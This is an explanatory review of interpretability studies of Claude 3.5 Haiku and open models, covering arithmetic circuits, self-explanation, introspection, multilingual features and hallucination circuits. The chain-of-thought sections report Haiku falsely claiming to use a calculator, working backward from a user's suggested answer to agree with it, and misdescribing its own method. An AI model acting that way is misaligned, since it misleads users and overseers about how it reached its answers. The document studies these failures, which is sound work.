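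The simplified graph has no carrying step; the rough estimate is precise enough to replace it. The third step doesn't really match anything in the graph either, since the features behind the estimate represent whole numbers near 36 and 60 rather than the digits 3 and 5. A better explanation would have been that the sum is around 92 and ends in 5, so it must be 95.

Haiku's reply therefore contains some accurate information, but it is not an accurate explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper about putting models' internal activity into words, makes the same distinction about verbal reports in general.

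Although the carry is missing from the attribution graphs, Haiku could represent one in the activity that ends up in the error nodes. Other models do represent carries. *Addition in Four Movements* found them in Llama, and Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used probes to find them in Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on sums of two, four and six digits.

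But Dalton could not reliably make the model use a different carry. Steering along the directions the probes had found didn't change the digits correctly. Patching in activity from a sum with the opposite carry didn't produce the predicted answer in any of 64 pairs of problems. A method that learns which part of the activity to swap succeeded in 12.5 per cent of pairs at best. The carry might be spread out in a way these methods miss, or the model might not rely on it. So even if a probe found a carry in Haiku, "carried the 1" would be a true account of how it got 95 only if the answer also depended on that carry.

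### Why Haiku describes the school method

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the gap to how Haiku learned the two skills. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating training text in which people describe carrying. Its ability to add came from training that adjusted its weights until its answers were right, which did not require a method people would recognise. Anthropic gives the same account in its summary, but only as something the result "may reflect".

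It is plausible that Haiku is repeating what it has read about addition, but no experiment tests this. The graph shows how Haiku reaches the answer "95", not how it produces its explanation, so there is no direct evidence of where "carried the 1" comes from. One test would be to change the features Haiku uses to add and see whether its description of the method changes too. If Haiku is repeating what it has read, it should still describe the school method.

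The question was also ambiguous, because "How did you get that?" can be a request for a method that justifies the answer. A person who simply remembered that 36+59 is 95 might well reply with the school method too. Haiku's reply is a good justification but an inaccurate account of how Haiku got the answer.

### Three reasons for writing an 8

Haiku explained the sum after it had answered, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Models often write out their working before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The model reads its earlier steps as it writes each new one, so these steps can be part of the computation. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

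Lindsey and colleagues compared three replies in which Haiku wrote the digit 8 at a crucial step, each time for a different reason. All three problems use the floor function, which rounds a number down to the nearest integer.

In the first problem, floor(5 × √0.64), the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the square root is 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4, and confirmed the user's answer. In the graph for the 8 in 0.8, features for 64 and for taking a square root lead to features for the square root of 64, which promote "8". Haiku therefore seems to have performed the step it wrote down. The user's answer, though correct, plays no part in the simplified graph.

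The second problem was floor(5 × cos(23423)), with no suggested answer. Haiku can't directly work out the cosine of such a large number. It wrote that it was "using a calculator", which it did not have, and gave the cosine as −0.8939 and the final answer as −5. The cosine of 23,423 radians is actually about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The simplified graph for the 8 in −0.8939 contains only features for a number that begins with 0 and shows no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without regard for the truth.

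In the third case, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the cosine problem again, but this time the user claimed to have got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 to get 4, and ended by "confirming your calculation". The reply reads as though Haiku had found the cosine first and then discovered that the user was right.

The graph suggests that Haiku instead worked backwards from the user's answer, 4, to a cosine that would produce it. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Features for the user's 4 and for the 5 in the upcoming multiplication lead to features for dividing by 5, then to a group for 4/5 = 0.8, which promotes "8". The exact value fits this account, because any cosine from 0.8 up to, but not including, 1 would give 4 after multiplying by 5 and rounding down, and Haiku wrote the one equal to 4/5.

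### Testing the backward calculation

To check this, the researchers suppressed five groups of features one at a time, each at −5×. The groups represented the user's 4, the 5, division by 5, the result 0.8, and saying "8". Haiku's probability of writing "8" after the decimal point fell from 67 per cent without intervention to 9 per cent or less in all five tests.

In three of the five tests, Haiku's most likely next token became "4", with a probability between 80 and 97 per cent. Perhaps the user's 4 still reached the output in those three tests, but Haiku no longer divided it by 5 and instead copied it straight after the decimal point. In the other two, the most likely tokens were "9" and "3".

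The researchers also ran a test that doesn't need an attribution graph, in which they changed the answer that the user claimed to have found. When the user claimed 1, 2 or 3, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, which is the user's number divided by 5, and agreed with the user. This is strong evidence that Haiku calculated backward from the user's answer, because it doesn't depend on the transcoder or on anyone's labels for its features. When the user claimed 3, Haiku's final answer was correct even though it had worked backward to a wrong cosine, so checking only the final answer would have missed the error.

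With the same changes to the square-root problem, Haiku wrote 0.8 and ended with 4 whatever the user claimed, as it should if it was really taking the square root. But even in this faithful example, Haiku wrote something false about its own work. When the user claimed 3, Haiku wrote that the user was right that its original calculation was incorrect, though the user had not mentioned any such calculation and Haiku's was correct.

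The claim that Haiku did no calculation for the unhinted cosine is harder to establish, because the graph may be missing part of what Haiku did. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it could at least have favoured likely digits. Cosines of random angles cluster near 1 and −1, and about 41 per cent of them have an absolute value of at least 0.8, so 8 or 9 is a sensible guess for the first decimal. Guessing this way would be a little better than making up a digit with no regard for the truth, but it still wouldn't be calculating the cosine.

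The graphs don't explain why Haiku works backwards from the user's answer for the cosine but calculates the square root itself, even though both prompts suggest an answer. The difference is presumably related to whether Haiku can do the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) or for using hints play a role. But their method treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it can't show why Haiku attends to the hint.

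The researchers also built these examples themselves and had a good idea of what they would find. Someone checking a model's reasoning in ordinary use would not know which step to suspect. The three cases show that graphs can sometimes expose unfaithful reasoning, but not how often Haiku's reasoning is unfaithful.

### Can models report on their own processing at all?

Several teams have since studied what models can report about their internal activity. Their results are relevant to the carry-the-one explanation, but none of these teams asked a model how it had done a sum and compared its reply with a traced circuit.

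*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a report that demonstrates introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. The model must not simply infer the report from text it has already written. It must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not merely turn the state into words.

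Lindsey cites Haiku's incorrect descriptions of its calculations as a failure of accuracy. But if Haiku recites the school method regardless of how it adds, its explanation also fails the test of grounding, since it would be correct only by coincidence even if Haiku did carry the 1.

To test for grounding, Lindsey injected the internal pattern for a word into a model's activity, told the model that this might happen, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best, with Opus 4.1 detecting and naming the word in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective layer and strength. None of the regular Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A variant of 3.5 Haiku trained to avoid refusals also detected injected words clearly more often than it gave false alarms. Lindsey warns that the models may invent much of what they add, such as how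 the injected thought feels.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to how a model got an earlier answer. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but if they also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity before that reply, it accepted the word as intended. The model must therefore be able to consult its earlier activity when it explains an answer. So Haiku's wrong explanation doesn't necessarily mean that language models can't look back at their earlier activity. However, some models showed this ability less clearly than Opus 4 and 4.1, and recalling a word is much simpler than describing a method.

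In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) dispute how much the injection experiments show. A model that notices only that something is unusual would give the same reports as one that recognises interference with its activity. They therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but its activity was left unaltered. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so their findings weaken the interpretation of his result but do not overturn it.

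They also argue that a report is evidence of introspection only if it needs information that isn't in the input. By this standard, Haiku's explanation would have been poor evidence even if accurate, because anyone who knows the school method could write it from the prompt "36+59" alone. The prompts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) avoid this problem by asking about injected words, but don't cover arithmetic.

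### A possible reason for the gap

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a possible reason why some steps are easier to report than others. They looked for internal patterns that, on average over many texts, make a model more likely to produce a particular word later. They call these patterns together the J-space, after the Jacobian matrix used to find them. Models can report what is in the J-space, but it accounts for less than a tenth of their processing, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

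Some arithmetic does appear in the J-space. When the researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared there, followed by "seven" in later layers. These are the results of the two steps, in order, and a person explaining the calculation might mention both.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 using features such as "a number near 60" and "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". No single token has either meaning, and each J-space pattern in the basic method corresponds to a single token. Haiku might therefore be able to report the sum but not the features that produce it. This would fit Lindsey and colleagues' account, but nobody has checked whether these features lie outside Haiku's J-space.

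### Training models to give better explanations

If models explain themselves badly because they learned from people's explanations, training them on accurate descriptions of their own processing might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this with open models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran experiments on a model's internals, then trained a copy of the model to predict the results in words.

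One task resembles the cosine problem with a suggested answer. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. Before training, Qwen3-8B was fully correct 9 per cent of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint mattered in roughly half. After training, it was fully correct 83 per cent of the time. A second task asked the model to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some of its internal activity. Training raised its score on that task from 5 per cent to 64 per cent.

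Li and colleagues also trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, to explain Qwen, but it reached only 58 per cent on the hints and 54 per cent on the replacements. Qwen's advantage suggests that it draws on something about its own internals rather than just learning general rules about how models behave. However, the trained copy explains the original model, which stays fixed, so this isn't quite a model explaining itself. The tasks also involve predicting what would happen after a particular change, which is easier to check than a description of a whole method. Nobody has yet applied this training to a circuit such as the one for 36+59.

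### When a written carry does matter

Dalton's study of Olmo comes closest to a retest on arithmetic, but it examines the steps a model writes before its answer. Dalton compared the model after three successive stages of training, the last of which used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program could check. Writing out the steps significantly improved accuracy on addition only after the last stage, by 6.2 percentage points. The steps written by the last-stage model also helped the earlier models more than their own steps did.

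To test whether the written carries mattered, Dalton blocked the model's attention to parts of its working and let it continue. Hiding the statement that used a carry did little more damage than hiding a random statement, probably because the model could recover the carry from the previous line, where it had worked it out. Hiding both lines changed the relevant digit of the final model's answer more often than hiding two random lines.

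Olmo therefore seems to use the carries it writes down, at least in part. The evidence is imperfect, because hiding both lines also affected other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing its answer. The timing of an explanation matters because a carry that Olmo writes before its answer can help produce that answer, whereas Haiku mentioned carrying the 1 only after it had written "95".

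## Does the model use the same features in English, French and Chinese?

Haiku can answer the same question in dozens of languages. It could have a separate circuit for each one, in which case its knowledge of opposites in English would be no help in French. Or it could convert every language into one set of shared features, find the answer there, and then translate it into the right language. The Dallas graph gives some evidence of sharing, since one of its "capital" features is active on words for a capital in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. But a feature that is active in several languages doesn't necessarily have the same effect in all of them.

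Lindsey and colleagues compared the graphs for one question in three languages. The English prompt is 'The opposite of "small" is', followed by an open quotation mark. The French prompt begins 'Le contraire de "petit" est', and the third is the Chinese equivalent. Haiku continues with "large", "grand" and the Chinese for "big". The graphs show that most of the computation in the middle of the model uses features common to all three languages, but that Haiku handles English differently from the other two at the output.

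### Three parts of one question

Each prompt has three parts: an operation (find the antonym), an operand (small) and an output language. Features for smallness are active on the word for "small" in each prompt. Features for antonyms are active in the middle layers at the last token. Together, these two groups activate "say large" features that respond to many languages.

A separate group of features tracks the language. Some are active on an open quotation mark in French text, and others at the beginning of a French document. These activate features for saying "large" in French, which combine with the shared "say large" features to produce "grand". The French graph also has an extra step near the start, because Haiku reads "contraire" as two tokens, "contr" and "aire", and has to combine them before the shared features for opposites become active.

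The simplified graphs for the three languages look almost identical, but the features behind them overlap only partly. The groups labelled multilingual contain 27 features, of which 20 were active on all three prompts and only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. These counts differ because a feature can be active on the Chinese prompt, for example, without influencing the Chinese answer enough to survive pruning. Haiku therefore represents the question in much the same way in each language, but uses a somewhat different mix of features to answer it. The 27 features come only from groups the researchers had already labelled multilingual, so 20 out of 27 isn't the shared proportion of the whole circuit.

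### Changing one part at a time

If the three parts are really separate, researchers should be able to change one and leave the others alone. Lindsey and colleagues tried this for each part, in each language, by suppressing one group of features and inserting another:

| Swap | Suppressed | Inserted | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | large | grand | "big" in Chinese |
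| Antonym to synonym | −5× | +6× | little | minuscule | "tiny" in Chinese |
| Small to hot | −0.5× | +1.5× | cold | froid | "cold" in Chinese |
| Language | −5× | +6× | "big" in Chinese | big | grand |

All nine swaps gave a suitable word. The synonym features came from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small", and the "hot" features came from the English antonym prompt with "hot" in place of "small". When the researchers inserted these features into the French and Chinese prompts, Haiku still answered in those languages. If Haiku had a separate antonym circuit for each language, features from an English prompt should have had little effect on the French and Chinese prompts, or should have pushed the answers into English.

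In the synonym swap, the answer changed only when the synonym features were inserted at about four times their activity on the original synonym prompt, and the researchers used six times. The threshold was fairly consistent across the three languages, which is some evidence that the features play the same role in each. But at ordinary strength they evidently don't control the operation by themselves. The features for the word "opposite" earlier in the prompt remained fully active during the swap, so Haiku was still receiving the original instruction. The "hot" features worked at close to their normal activity, so that swap is stronger evidence about how Haiku normally behaves.

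Inserting the synonym features doesn't appear to be the same as suppressing the antonym features, because the two groups' directions aren't opposite. Every synonym feature's encoder direction has a positive inner product with every antonym feature's, so the two kinds respond to partly similar input. The lowest inner product between their decoder directions is only slightly negative, so their outputs aren't opposites either.

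Activity elsewhere in the circuit mostly changed where it should have. Replacing "small" with "hot" cut the "say large" features to 12 per cent of normal or less and left the antonym features at about their usual level. Changing French to English or Chinese to French kept the shared features at or above normal, but changing English to Chinese reduced the shared antonym and "say large" features to roughly two-thirds and three-quarters of normal. Haiku still gave the right Chinese word, but the drop shows that language isn't completely independent of the rest of the circuit.

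### How "small" becomes "large"

The graph leaves out the most important step in this circuit, which is how "small" becomes "large". The antonym features seem to do this by changing which tokens attention heads attend to. Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it shows an edge between the "small" and "large" features but not why the meaning is reversed. Lindsey and colleagues present this as a concrete counterexample to their own method.

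Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt with a method that also breaks down attention. It treats the strength with which one token attends to another as a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. They found that a limited set of attention heads carries out the step from "small" to "large". When they suppressed the "opposite" features at the attending token, Haiku became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to answer "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing adjective features at the attended token had a similar but smaller effect.

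So the "opposite" features help direct these heads to the adjective, and the heads may then reverse its meaning themselves. A forum post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, describes heads that map words to their opposites, such as "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south", in open models of various sizes and designs. The post identifies these heads from the fixed transformation that each one applies to whatever it attends to. Lindsey and colleagues had suspected that Haiku has such heads, and the new results fit that idea.

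Kamath and colleagues tested only the French version, so it is still unknown whether the same heads do this in English and Chinese. Attention heads can work across languages. A 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes heads that match a word with its translation or antonym elsewhere in a text.

### How much do translated texts have in common?

Besides the question about opposites, Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs for three other simple prompts in the same languages, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. In each case, a small group of features was active in all three languages and led to the answer. These features made up 0.8 to 2.6 per cent of the nodes in a graph, but 10 to 58 per cent of the paths ran through them. They are clearly more important than their number suggests, though at the low end of that range nine-tenths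 of the paths bypass them. The researchers report no interventions on these three circuits.

For a broader measure, they used paragraphs on a wide range of topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version and computed, for one layer and one pair of languages at a time,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

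where $A$ is the set of features active on the paragraph in one language and $B$ is the set active on its translation. The top counts the features active on both versions, and the bottom counts those active on either. Suppose, to invent an example, that 300 features are active on the English version, 300 on the French version, and 100 on both. The total number of different features is 500, so the overlap is 0.2, although a third of the features in each version also appear in the other.

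Some features are active on almost any text, so a paragraph and its translation would share some features even if Haiku represented meaning separately in each language. The researchers therefore also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Only the overlap above this baseline can come from the shared meaning of a translation.

The overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle, as we would expect if the early layers turn the words of each language into concepts and the late layers turn concepts back into words. But the scale on the published charts runs only to about 0.3, so even in the middle layers, most features active on either version were active on only one. Some of that difference may reflect wording and grammar rather than meaning, since the measure counts every feature active anywhere in a paragraph, whatever it represents.

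The researchers made the same measurements on a smaller model with 18 layers. Haiku had more overlap, especially for the pairs that include Chinese, which uses a different script from English and French. Both models had more overlap between English and French, and the difference between the models was smaller for that pair. According to Anthropic's summary, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. The summary doesn't specify the pair of languages or the layer, and a single ratio can't describe all three pairs equally well.

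The summary's claim that shared circuitry increases with model scale is also broad for a comparison of two models. Each model has its own transcoder, and the measured overlap depends on how finely that transcoder divides concepts. If one transcoder has a single feature for "small" and the other has separate features for it in French and in Chinese, the overlap will differ even if the models represent the word in the same way.

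### Do language models think in English?

Most language models learn mainly from English text, and many people think they translate other languages into English, think in English and translate back. Two earlier studies of open models found some evidence for this idea. Both used the logit lens, which turns the vectors at earlier layers into token scores, using the same step the model normally applies to the last layer. This gives a rough idea of which word the model would predict at each layer.

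Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90 per cent English and only 0.13 per cent Chinese. In one prompt, the model had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. Earlier layers gave "flower" before the last layer gave the right Chinese character. Averages over many words showed the same pattern. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the first 40 or so favoured no sensible word, the next 30 favoured the English word, and only the last ten favoured the Chinese one.

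Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers of Llama 2 as working with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model has seen much more English. They don't conclude that it translates into English. The logit lens detects only the part of a vector that lines up with output tokens, and until about layer 70 this alignment was, by their measure, only around 20 per cent of the typical alignment between output tokens. Most of each vector could therefore represent things that no single token expresses, such as the context or the language required. The detour through English was also weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. The probability of the Chinese word then rose alongside that of its English equivalent, or even ahead of it.

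*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) makes the stronger claim that models choose some words in English first, even when writing in another language. The researchers had four open models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In a French sentence about a boat, Llama 3.1 70B seemed to choose "water", "lake" and "sun" in English first, but not small grammatical words such as "du" and "le". For Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English was 71 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, 69 in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 in Llama 3.1 70B and 41 in Aya 23 35B. Of the four models, Aya was trained on the most languages, 23, and Gemma on the fewest.

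Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards particular topics. To get a French sentence about animals, for example, they could compute the steering vector from French or English sentences. The English vectors generally worked best, even though the prompt and output were in another language. The researchers argue that vectors from every language should work about equally well if the models used a universal space of concepts.

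The steering evidence is harder to dismiss than the logit lens results, because steering tests what changes the output. But a model trained on far more English may simply represent a topic more clearly when it processes English sentences, which would then give a better vector for a concept that all the languages share. Some of the study's own results suggest a good deal of sharing. Vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages, particularly in the early middle layers. When the researchers blended a model's internal states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch, the model mostly still gave the right answer.

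Lindsey and colleagues take a position close to Wendler's, concluding that Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features in its middle layers, with English as the default output. Two details of the antonym graphs support the claim that English is the default. The shared "say large" features often have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the French and Chinese words, which depend more on features for saying the word in a particular language. Also, the features for an open quotation mark in English promote the English word mainly by suppressing features that would otherwise work against it, including one that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and lowers it in other languages, especially English.

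If other models work the same way, this would help explain why the logit lens shows English words in their middle layers. A shared feature for largeness that connects more strongly to "large" than to "grand" will look like an English word when the logit lens converts it into token scores, even if the feature responds equally to both languages. The late layers would then have to overcome the English default to answer in French.

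The swaps can't show whether the shared features are English or multilingual. A model that translated every prompt into English before working on it would also have the same features active on all three prompts, and English "hot" features would work just as well in its French and Chinese circuits. Which label fits depends largely on how closely the features are tied to English words compared with words in other languages. The underlying question, whether a model needs English to develop shared features at all, is easier to test.

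### Models that never saw English

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models from scratch so that they could control the mix of languages. Most of these models learned English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for them and gave each feature a score for how evenly it is active across languages:

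$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)} \qquad H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here $A_l(f)$ is the number of text samples in language $l$ on which feature $f$ is active, and $p_l(f)$ is that language's share of the total. $H(f)$ is the entropy of these shares, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, and one equally common in all five languages scores 1.

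In the 12-layer models, the average score rose from the early layers to the middle ones and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English in their training data. Llama 3.2 1B, included for comparison, showed the same pattern. The researchers then trained a 12-layer model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its average score also rose and then fell, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Shared features can therefore develop without English or any other dominant language.

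A high score means that a feature is active about equally often in each language, but the feature may not represent the same thing in each. A feature for commas could score highly. The overlap measure used on Haiku is better at picking out shared meaning because it compares translations with unrelated texts. Harrasse and colleagues partly make up for this weakness with attribution graphs of individual sentences, including some antonym prompts. These graphs also have groups of multilingual features in the middle layers and mostly language-specific features in the early and late layers.

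Training on a larger share of English text still increased the overlap between other languages' features and English ones, from 77 to 84 per cent. In both the small models and Llama, the dominant language also had fewer late features of its own that were active on most of its tokens. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs fewer features to mark its default language, which agrees with the account of English in Haiku.

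These late features strongly influence the output language. A few are active on 50 to 100 per cent of the tokens in their language. When the researchers set one language's features to zero and added another's, words in the new language moved well up the model's ranking of predictions, but getting exactly the right word usually took further changes. They also found, though not consistently, early features like the ones that track the language in Haiku, which are active after a quotation mark. All three antonym prompts given to Haiku end with an open quotation mark, so those features may matter less in ordinary sentences.

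Anthropic's summary suggests that shared features let Claude learn something in one language and apply it in another. None of the experiments on Haiku tests this. The small models also shared features across languages, but they did better in English even when all five languages had equal shares of the training text. Part of the problem was converting words into the shared features. The models often received Arabic words in small fragments, which layers up to the third reassembled. Converting the shared features back into words was also a problem. When the researchers gave a model more training in Arabic, Chinese or German, its features changed most in the late layers.

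The largest of these purpose-built models has about 178 million weights, so the results may not apply to a model like Haiku. The 4-layer models didn't show the rise and fall, which suggests that a model needs a certain depth before its layers specialize in this way.

### Multilingual units in other open models

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the Dallas question through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so their results don't depend on how a transcoder divides up concepts. Their groups of neurons for "capital" and "state" each include one neuron labeled "multilingual" and one labeled "English-specific". An English question can therefore use both shared and language-specific neurons. But the labels are based on automatic descriptions of the neurons, and the question is in English, so this example doesn't test whether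 the multilingual neurons do the same job in French or Chinese.

A feature that is active in every language may not have the same effect in each. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) studies sparse autoencoder features that recur when Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 translate between languages such as English, Arabic and Vietnamese. It tests whether a feature that starts a translation still does so when the prompt, the source language and the target language change. For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues ran tests of this kind only on the antonym circuit. The translated paragraphs show that many features recur across languages, but not that these features have the same effect in each language.

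## Why does the model decline some questions and invent answers to others?

Haiku knows the answers to the questions about Dallas, small sums and opposites. When it doesn't know an answer, it sometimes admits this and sometimes invents one, which researchers call hallucination. Lindsey and colleagues investigated why, starting with a made-up person called Michael Batkin.

Given only the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continues with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. Training on text prediction rewards guessing a sport, because text that begins this way nearly always continues with one. Later training discourages such guesses when the model acts as an assistant, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for a circuit that suppresses them.

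Attribution graphs show a circuit that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer by default, unless features for something familiar suppress it. The circuit may also explain an invented answer, in which Haiku recognised a researcher's name and credited him with somebody else's paper. Models from other developers also distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but some hardly ever decline to answer.

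### A default that familiar names switch off

The attribution graph for "I", the first word of Haiku's apology, shows two competing paths. One starts from features for sport and raises the probability of naming a sport. The other has the stronger effect on this prompt, and it leads to the apology through can't-answer features. In other texts, these features are active when an assistant says it lacks information or disputes the premise of a question.

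The can't-answer features get direct input from features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and an assistant, so the format of the conversation seems to switch them on whatever the question. They also get input from unknown-name features. These respond to the separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" and to a feature for first names, so they too are probably active for any name unless something suppresses them.

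When the question is about Michael Jordan, the can't-answer features are inactive or much weaker, and Haiku answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate known-answer features, which are active when a user asks about a person or thing the model probably has information about. The Jordan features and the known-answer features both have negative edges to the can't-answer features.

A model can't have a feature for every name it has never seen. If it declines by default, it can rely on features for people it knows. Recognising Jordan is then enough to cancel the default, and the model doesn't have to identify Batkin as unknown.

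Some parts of the account have better support than others. Lindsey and colleagues labeled the unknown-name features by their role in the graph, but these features are active on last names in general. They also don't report the most direct test of the default, which would be to suppress the assistant features on the Batkin question and see whether Haiku guesses a sport again. They did suppress such features on a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. Haiku then replied with a warning instead of its usual refusal. This suggests the assistant format promotes refusals, but declining a dangerous request may involve a different circuit.

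### Turning the features up and down

To test the circuit, the researchers changed each group of features on both questions, which asked for an answer in one word:

| Question about | Change | Most likely start of Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I", beginning an apology, 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known-answer features, +5× | Chess, 51% |
| Batkin | Unknown-name features, −20× | Chess, 88% |
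| Batkin | Can't-answer features, −10× | Chess, 39% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball, 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known-answer features, −20× | "Hypothetical", "Playoffs", "Underspecified" and similar, 91% |
| Jordan | Can't-answer features, +20× | "I", beginning a refusal, 54% |
| Jordan | Unknown-name features, +20× | Basketball, 99% |

All three changes to the question made Haiku invent a sport for Batkin. Chess was already the most likely sport before any change, with a probability of 0.01 per cent. The changes therefore seem to have removed the apology and exposed an existing guess, which fits the idea of two competing paths.

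The results for Jordan fit the circuit less closely. As expected, suppressing the known-answer features made Haiku express uncertainty about a fact it can normally recall. But Haiku didn't give its usual apology, even though the can't-answer features rose to three times their level on the Batkin question. The output "Playoffs" doesn't express doubt either, so the intervention may have disrupted more than the decision to answer.

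Activating the unknown-name features didn't make Haiku decline. The can't-answer features reached only 8 per cent of their level for Batkin, and stronger steering disrupted the model before it produced a refusal. The features for Jordan may still have been suppressing the can't-answer features. If so, the result is compatible with the circuit, but it also means that an unfamiliar-name signal can't override recognition. Alternatively, the unknown-name features may matter less than the graph suggests, and their label is the least certain of the three.

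Most of these interventions also used 10 or 20 times the normal activity, whereas the Texas swap needed only twice. Lindsey and colleagues again take these high strengths as a sign that their features capture only part of the mechanism.

### A paper Karpathy didn't write

Haiku also hallucinates without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy didn't co-write that paper, but it is a plausible guess because it is famous and in his field. That doesn't explain why Haiku guessed at all. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Haiku study, it said it couldn't confidently name one.

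The graph for Batson resembles the one for Batkin. Assistant features and two features for unknown names activate the can't-answer features, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan question are active. When the researchers raised the known-answer features to 5×, Haiku described Batson as a researcher with several papers but still didn't give a title. At 15×, it called him an American author and invented a book about business ethics, "The Batson Principle".

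The reply at 5× shows that Haiku can treat a person as familiar and still respond that it lacks a particular fact. The unknown-name and can't-answer features had already fallen to 10 per cent or less of their reference level, so something else probably caused Haiku to decline to answer later in the sentence.

For Karpathy, several of the known-answer features are active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppress the unknown-name and can't-answer features. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features, the other two groups became more active, and with enough suppression Haiku declined to name a paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's familiar name switched off the default refusal even though Haiku lacked the answer, and that once Haiku had started to answer, it produced the most plausible title it could.

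The experiment supports the claim that the known-answer features helped Haiku answer. It is weaker evidence that their activity was a mistake, because suppressing them also made Haiku hesitate on the Jordan question, which it could answer correctly. Weak activity in these features can't be the whole explanation, because they reached 28 per cent of their Jordan level on the Batkin question and Haiku still declined to answer.

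Haiku also seems to have had at least one correct answer stored. One of the replies printed with the experiment starts with the same wrong paper, attributes it mainly to other authors, and then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. The original error may therefore have come partly from failing to retrieve the right title, as well as from failing to notice that it was missing.

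Haiku knew Karpathy's field and apparently one of his papers, so his case doesn't fit the description in Anthropic's summary, that such misfires can happen when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The paper claims only that at least some hallucinations come from a misfire of this circuit. One example can support that claim, but it can't show how common the cause is, or whether it applies to errors that don't involve a familiar name, such as the cosine Haiku made up.

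### Known and unknown names in Gemma and Llama

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, published four months before the Haiku papers, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found related features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

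They then used sparse autoencoders to find the features active on the last token of each name, and gave every feature a score:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f^{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown names on which the feature is active, and $f^{\text{known}}$ is the share of known names on which it is active. A feature active on every unknown name and no known one would score 1. To find a general feature, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the four types of item was highest. They found a known-entity feature the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

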